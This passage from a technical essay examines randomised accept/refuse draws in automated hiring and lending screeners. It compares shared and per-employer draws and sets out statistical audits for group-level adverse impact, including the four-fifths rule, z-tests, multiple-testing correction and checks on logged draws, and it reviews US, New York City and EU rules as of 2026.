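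When p differs between employers, a person's chance of being accepted by at least one of them under a shared draw is only their chance at the most generous employer. If an applicant's p values at five employers are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance that all five refuse is 40% under a shared draw and 7% under separate draws.

Any of the designs can produce either result, depending on what the vendor reuses.

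| Design | Separate draws (3% refused by all) | One shared draw (50% refused by all) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature, or a choice the model draws itself | Each employer runs the model afresh | The vendor runs it once and forwards the answer, or reuses the seed for an identical request |
| Persona panel | Each employer picks a judge | The vendor gives the applicant one judge for all employers |
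| Lottery outside the model | Each employer draws | The vendor draws once |
| Hash of the file | Each employer uses a different hash | All use the same hash and receive the same file |
| Keyed hash of identity | The hashed text names the employer | The text omits the employer and the key is the same |

If the file is hashed the same way for every employer, someone who rewrites the covering letter for each of five employers gets five draws, while someone who sends all five the same application gets one.

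None of these designs helps if the shared model gives a person p = 0 at every employer. The pymetrics rule has no random draw, so the vendor would first have to give people near the cut-off a p between 0 and 1, as in a partial lottery. Playing the games badly on one day would still lower a person's p at every employer until the 330 days were over.

### Naming the employer in the hash

A keyed hash of an applicant's identity gives a separate draw for each employer, as long as the hashed text includes the employer's name. In the next table, the vendor screens Ana for five employers at p = 0.5, using one secret key. The values of u are invented.

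| Employer in the hashed text | u | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No name, same text for all five | 0.62 | All five refuse |
| Employer A | 0.71 | Refuse |
| Employer B | 0.38 | Accept |
| Employer C | 0.90 | Refuse |
| Employer D | 0.55 | Refuse |
| Employer E | 0.12 | Accept |

Ana's result at B gives no information about her result at C. The vendor should use a fixed identifier for each employer, such as its company registration number. Otherwise, an employer that changed its trading name would give every refused applicant a new draw.

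The label makes u differ between employers but leaves p shared, so applicants can still use one employer to prepare for another. If two employers use the same model, a reworded résumé that gets a higher p at the first will also get it at the second. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* discusses the worry that one algorithm gives everyone a single target to game, but replies that separate algorithms may also invite gaming, because an applicant can pick one firm and tailor the application to its algorithm. Averaging the scores of several algorithms would make such tailoring less worthwhile, since a trick that raises one algorithm's score would raise the average only a little.

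### When the number of jobs is fixed

The gap between 3% and 50% applies to screening decisions with no limit on how many people pass, but jobs are limited, which changes the result. Suppose five employers have 100 places each, and the same 1,000 near-identical people apply to all five. With a shared draw and p = 0.5, 500 people get five offers each and fill the 500 places. With separate draws at p = 0.5, about 969 people would get at least one offer, far more than the 500 places available. The employers would have to lower p to about 0.13, and half of the applicants would again get nothing.

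Peng and Garg prove the general version, in which the same number of people go without a job under shared and separate evaluations. Under shared evaluation, everyone who gets a job gets their favourite employer, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. In the example, people with a lucky shared draw choose among five offers, while most people who get any offer under separate draws get only one.

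Separate draws also make applying widely more important. At p = 0.13, someone who can manage only one application has a 13% chance of a job, compared with 50% for someone who sends five. Under the shared draw, both have a 50% chance. Kim and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern in simulated markets with 30 firms. When firms ranked people at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one. When all firms used the same language model, they were only about twice as likely.

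People who send many applications often have more money. Peng and Garg cite US college admissions, where students who sent 15 or more applications through a common online form were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. People with less money can also have the advantage, since unemployed people may have more time to apply than people with jobs.

A vendor that screens for all the employers can choose between these outcomes, but a single employer can't, because the result depends on what the others do. Separate draws spread interviews more widely, and a wasted interview place matters little. When the number of jobs is fixed, separate draws mainly change who is left out, and they favour people who keep applying.

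### Ordinary job search and shopping around

The formula for resubmitting to one employer five times also works for applying once to each of five employers. Unlike resubmitting, though, applying to other employers doesn't change the share of applicants that the first employer accepts. If employer A refuses Ana and employer B accepts her, A still accepts the share it intended. B has its own places to fill and its own reasons for choosing p, and no one has committed to only half of job seekers finding work.

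A lender with several websites is in a different position. Suppose it lends through five websites under different names, and its policy is to approve 30% of a certain kind of applicant. If each website makes its own random draw, a person who tries all five has an 83% chance of at least one approval. The lender then approves about 832 of every 1,000 such people instead of 300, even if everyone stops applying after the first approval. Each website's log still records a 30% approval rate.

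The hashed text should therefore name whoever owns the policy and bears the losses, which here is the lender. All five websites then return the same decision, so an applicant gains nothing by trying more of them. An applicant who sees five brands may think she had five separate assessments, so the refusal should name the company that made the decision.

In other cases, the number of random draws should depend on who makes the decision. Two banks that lend their own money decide separately even if they buy the same scoring model, so each should have its own draw. When several shops pass applications to one bank for approval, the bank is the only decider. If a company has ten warehouses and each fills its own vacancies, ten applications are ten decisions, but if head office fills all the vacancies from one list, a person should have one draw for the list.

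Separate lenders may still have reason to worry about people who apply everywhere. A job seeker can usually take only one full-time job, but a borrower approved by five banks could take five loans and be unable to repay them. The banks could share records of approved loans so that p falls for someone who has just borrowed. They don't need to share refusals for this, and sharing them would let one unlucky draw reduce a person's chances at other banks.

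## Checking that deployed decisions match the target in every group

Counting people instead of applications would give the lender with five websites a correct overall approval rate. But an overall rate can hide groups of people, or particular jobs, where the share of acceptances is far from the target, as happened in the pymetrics data.

### Acceptable totals, unequal positions

Where applicants reported their race, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The four-fifths rule, a common US standard, divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The lowest ratio here is 0.90, for Black applicants, so the pooled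 figures raise no concern under this rule. Pymetrics' own researchers also pooled the data in an earlier analysis and found no cause for concern.

US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues explain why with an example: if a system recommended only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, the two overall rates could still be equal. They therefore tested each position separately, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was also too large to put down to chance. The test for chance is

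z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group, s₂ is the other group's rate, s is the rate for both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. If the true rates are equal, z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. If a position selects 60% of 300 White applicants and 45% of 60 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and z is 2.1, so the position counts. With the same rates but only 40 Black applicants, the position doesn't count because z falls to 1.8.

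Running the test on hundreds of positions produces false alarms. There was enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, and a 5% error rate could flag about 39 by chance. Bommasani and colleagues reduce the number of false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each test has a P-value (unrelated to the acceptance probability p), which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates are equal. The correction sorts the P-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/772, the second with twice that, and so on. It finds the last P-value that is under its limit, then flags that position and all those before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should then be false alarms.

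| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After correction, 82 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and about 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. If every group had been recommended for the flagged positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have passed. Pooling all the positions hid the problem, and pooling them by occupation revealed it only in architecture and engineering, where ratios were below 0.8.

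About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect this makes their figures too low, partly because they had to leave out positions with too few reports. Adverse impact doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need and that no less discriminatory alternative would work as well.

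The four-fifths rule, used alone, gives many false alarms for a policy that draws lots. If everyone in two groups of 50 has a 0.3 probability of acceptance, the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates falls below 0.8 more than 40% of the time. The rule also doesn't measure whether a policy meets its targets. With targets of 30% for one group and 20% for another, a system could match both exactly and still have a ratio of 0.67. An auditor therefore has to compare each group with its own target as well as with the other groups.

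### The audit in five steps

1. **Fix the targets.** The auditor writes down a target for each group before seeing any decisions, and where it comes from. If the deployer has a rule for p, the group's target is the average p that the rule should give its members. If the target comes from past human decisions, the auditor should check whether reviewers treated similar files from different groups alike, because otherwise a perfect match would copy their bias. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-offs for different races or sexes, so a US employer's targets should differ only where the applications do.
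2. **Collect the decisions.** The auditor takes the first decision for each person from the live system and counts invalid answers as a separate category. Later submissions go into a second count, which shows how much people gain by resubmitting.
3. **Compute the total variation distance (TV) and subtract the chance error.** With two options, a target share q and n people, a perfect sampler's average TV is about 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/n). It shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many people.
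4. **Test the fit.** For each option, the auditor squares the gap between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. This is the chi-square statistic. With two options, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time if the policy is on target.
5. **Repeat for every group.** This includes combinations such as older women, and the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

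The table applies these steps to 2,000 people with a target of 30% in every group.

| Group | People | Accepted | TV | Chance error | Excess TV | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 315 (35%) | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 10.7 |
| B | 900 | 225 (25%) | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 10.7 |
| C | 100 | 36 (36%) | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 1.7 |
| D | 100 | 24 (24%) | 0.060 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 1.7 |
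| All | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 0 | 0.008 | −0.008 | 0 |

The overall rate matches the 30% target exactly, but the rates in groups A and B clearly differ from it, even after correcting for four tests. The rates in groups C and D are further from 30%, but those groups are so small that the gaps could easily be due to chance.

If the intended acceptance probability p differs between applicants, the auditor can add up the values of p to get the expected number of acceptances. For independent draws, the variance of the number of acceptances is the sum of p(1 − p) over the applicants.

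### How many decisions an audit needs

To measure an acceptance rate near q to within a given margin 95% of the time, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / margin²

| Margin at a 30% target | People in one group | People in 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | about 1,600 |
| 5 points | 323 | about 6,500 |
| 3 points | 896 | about 18,000 |
| 1 point | 8,067 | about 161,000 |

About 900 decisions are enough to estimate a 30% rate to within three points, so 20 separate groups need about 18,000 in total. If the groups overlap, as men and people over 40 do, one decision can count towards several groups and the total is lower. Getting 900 decisions for a group that makes up 1% of applicants would take about 90,000 applications.

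These numbers are minimums. If a group's true rate is three points off target, an audit of 900 people in that group detects the difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,850 people. The correction matters because, without it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 groups falls outside its margin even when all of them are on target.

The training programme has only 1,000 applicants. If the auditor divides them into 20 groups of 50, each group's rate has a margin of error of 13 points, so any rate from 17% to 43% would be consistent with the target. The auditor can narrow this margin by combining several intakes, using fewer groups, or adding test applications. The target may be uncertain too. If it comes from 200 past human decisions, it has its own margin of about six points.

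The formula also assumes that each person's draw is independent. If a deployer hashes clusters of similar applications so that each cluster shares one draw, 900 people in 25 equal clusters give the auditor only 25 independent draws, and the margin is 18 points instead of three.

### Subgroup match in opinion studies

Several 2026 studies of simulated survey answers, including those by Jang and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, made comparisons by group. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories. It took the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of sampling answers, which removes sampling error on the model's side.

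One of their scores, which supports two main measures, is 100% for a perfect match and penalizes near misses less than distant answers. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94.6% on questions that did not mention religion, but both scored about 90% on religious questions. For a two-option question, this score is 100% minus TV, so 90% would mean 100 acceptances too many or too few among 1,000 applicants.

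On the two main measures, however, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well on religious and other questions, and Gemini did slightly better on the religious ones. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results. A good average can also hide a very poor match in one place. The smallest Llama 3.2 model scored above 91% on non-religious questions, but in Taiwan its answers on religion differed from people's by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese.

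Shankar and colleagues used shares for whole countries as targets, so a high score for India doesn't show that a model matches the opinions of Indian Muslims. They examined minorities in separate bias tests. In one, GPT-4o-mini tended to rate negative descriptions of Shia and Sunni Muslims, Jains and Parsis as more plausible than positive ones, and did the reverse for Hindus and Sikhs. That test measures how the model portrays a group, not whether it answers as members of the group would. Similarly, a test for stereotypes can't replace a count of decisions by group in a hiring audit.

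### The right share of the wrong people

A policy can be bad even when its decisions match the target in every group. Suppose a group has 300 strong, 300 middling and 300 weak applicants, and the policy is meant to accept them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively.

| Applicants | Intended acceptances | If the model ignores the files | If the model ranks them backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
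| 300 strong | 180 | 90 | 15 |
| 300 middling | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| 300 weak | 15 | 90 | 180 |
| Total | 270 | 270 | 270 |

All three systems accept 30% of the group and have a TV of 0. The auditor can tell them apart by repeating the test within bands of people of similar strength. The measure of strength must not come from the model under audit, because a model that ranks people backwards would also put them in the wrong bands. Ratings by several human reviewers would work, and so would records of how accepted people did later. A lottery helps provide those records, since it accepts some people from every band with a p above 0.

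An auditor can also use pairs of constructed résumés, like those of Castleman and colleagues, because the auditor knows whether one résumé in each pair is better. The auditor needs both unequal pairs and equal ones, where a good screener declines to choose. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B correctly declined in 96% of equal pairs but picked the better candidate in only 72% of unequal ones, because it often declined there too. Llama 3.1 8B picked the better candidate in 74% of unequal pairs but declined in only 18% of equal ones.

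Castleman and colleagues also had the models choose between equally qualified candidates from different groups. Each group's candidates should win about half of their pairs. GPT-5 came close, while several other models chose White men less often than candidates from other groups. This test detects bias between groups but not noise, because a model that chose at random would pass, as would one that always picked the first résumé if the order was random.

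The constructed résumés were somewhat easier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices in unequal pairs fell by about 9 percentage points on average. An auditor should therefore include some of the deployer's real files.

For a policy that includes a lottery, the auditor should apply these tests to p, the probability of acceptance, rather than to single decisions. A better résumé should have a higher p, and two equal résumés should have nearly the same p. Single decisions can mislead. If one résumé has p = 0.6, another has p = 0.3 and the draws are independent, the system has a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) of accepting the weaker one and refusing the stronger one, even when it is working correctly.

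### What each kind of draw lets an auditor test

How an auditor can measure p depends on how long each draw lasts.

| Kind of draw | Sending one file many times | Another way to measure p |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each submission | The share of acceptances approaches p | None needed |
| Hash of the whole file | Always the same answer | Make harmless edits, such as extra spaces, to get new draws |
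| Single threshold for everyone | Always the same answer | Read p from the log |
| Fixed draw per person | Always the same answer | Use many people, test identities or the log |

Auditing is easiest when the system makes a fresh draw for every submission. An auditor can send one file 900 times to measure its p to within three points, then send a copy with a different name 900 times to measure the difference in p to within about four points. This can reveal unequal treatment of a single pair of files. But applicants who can resubmit freely can exploit the same access, so the deployer should give the auditor a separate channel.

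With a fixed draw, a model might refuse all 900 copies of a file from one person, just as a model that refuses everyone would. The auditor could instead send the file under 900 test identities, which the software hashes like real ones. The auditor should choose these identities and not reveal them in advance, so that the deployer can't treat them differently.

A log of p and u reduces the sample size problem. The 900 figure applies when the auditor sees only acceptances and refusals. If the logged p values for a group of 50 average 0.24 and the target is 0.30, the policy has missed its target for those people. An auditor with only the decisions would expect to see about 12 acceptances instead of 15, a gap that chance could easily produce.

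### Checking the logged draws

The log is useful only if its numbers are genuine, and the auditor can test that in several ways.

- **Decisions.** Every acceptance should have u below p, and every refusal should not.
- **Spread.** The share of draws below any value x should be close to x. With 1,000 independent draws, the largest gap should exceed about 0.043 only 5% of the time.
- **Groups.** The average u should be near 0.5 in every group. For 900 people, the 95% margin is about 0.02, and for 50 people it is 0.08.
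- **Near misses.** If 1,000 people have p = 0.3, about ten draws should fall within 0.01 below it and ten within 0.01 above. An excess of narrow refusals suggests that someone lowered p after seeing u.
- **Completeness.** Every applicant should appear once. Otherwise, the deployer could make several draws and log only the one it liked.

These tests can't detect favours to a few people. If an operator chose a key that gave ten friends low draws, the other 990 draws would still look random. So the auditor has to recompute each person's u from their identity, a key the deployer committed to beforehand, and a public random value. Recomputing every draw takes seconds. If the auditor can check only a sample, and 1% of the log entries are false, 300 random entries have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

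The US diversity visa lottery failed a simple check of this kind. In May 2011, the State Department cancelled that year's results because more than 90% of the winners had registered in the first two days of a 30-day period. If entries had arrived evenly, a fair draw would have picked about 7% of the winners from those days. The department blamed a programming error and held a new draw, although about 22,000 people had already learned they had won. Comparing the winners' registration dates with everyone else's was enough to reveal the fault without access to the software.

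Kroll and colleagues use this lottery as an example in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article with the same title as Princeton CITP's post. They want officials to be able to prove that they applied one announced rule to everyone and did not choose it to favour anyone. The operator commits to the decision rule as well as the random key, then publishes a zero-knowledge proof for each decision. This cryptographic proof shows that the committed rule and key produce that result from the person's data, without revealing the rule, the key or the data.

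Such a proof would cover both p and u, while a proof of the draw alone covers only u. It would be practical for a short scoring formula but would take much more computation for a large language model. It can't show that the rule is good, so the auditor would still have to compare groups and test whether stronger applications have better chances.

### What the law requires

The four-fifths rule has an uncertain future in US federal law. It comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make employers liable for unequal results alone (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Courthouse News). A proposal to withdraw them has gone to the White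 House for review (*EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, Law360). The ratio remains a useful statistic whatever happens to the guidelines.

The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first US law of its kind on automated hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups' rates. For tools that output a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An audit of the scores would therefore not cover any random draw made afterwards.

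The city's guidance also gives an example in which a vendor pools data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that pooling obscures differences between positions, so an audit that follows the example could miss the kind of adverse impact they found. They add that employers have had wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, November 2026) reported that the responsible city agency had gained staff, funding and a data analysis division, and it advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

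The EU AI Act classes many systems for hiring, admission to education and credit scoring as high-risk, but most duties for these systems do not apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was a delay in the technical standards, of which only one, on quality management, had appeared by then. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged.

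The Act as published in 2024 also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. It doesn't specifically require a record of the random draw. A deployer that runs one intake a year would need to keep p and u for longer than six months so that an auditor could combine several intakes to reach 900 people in each group.
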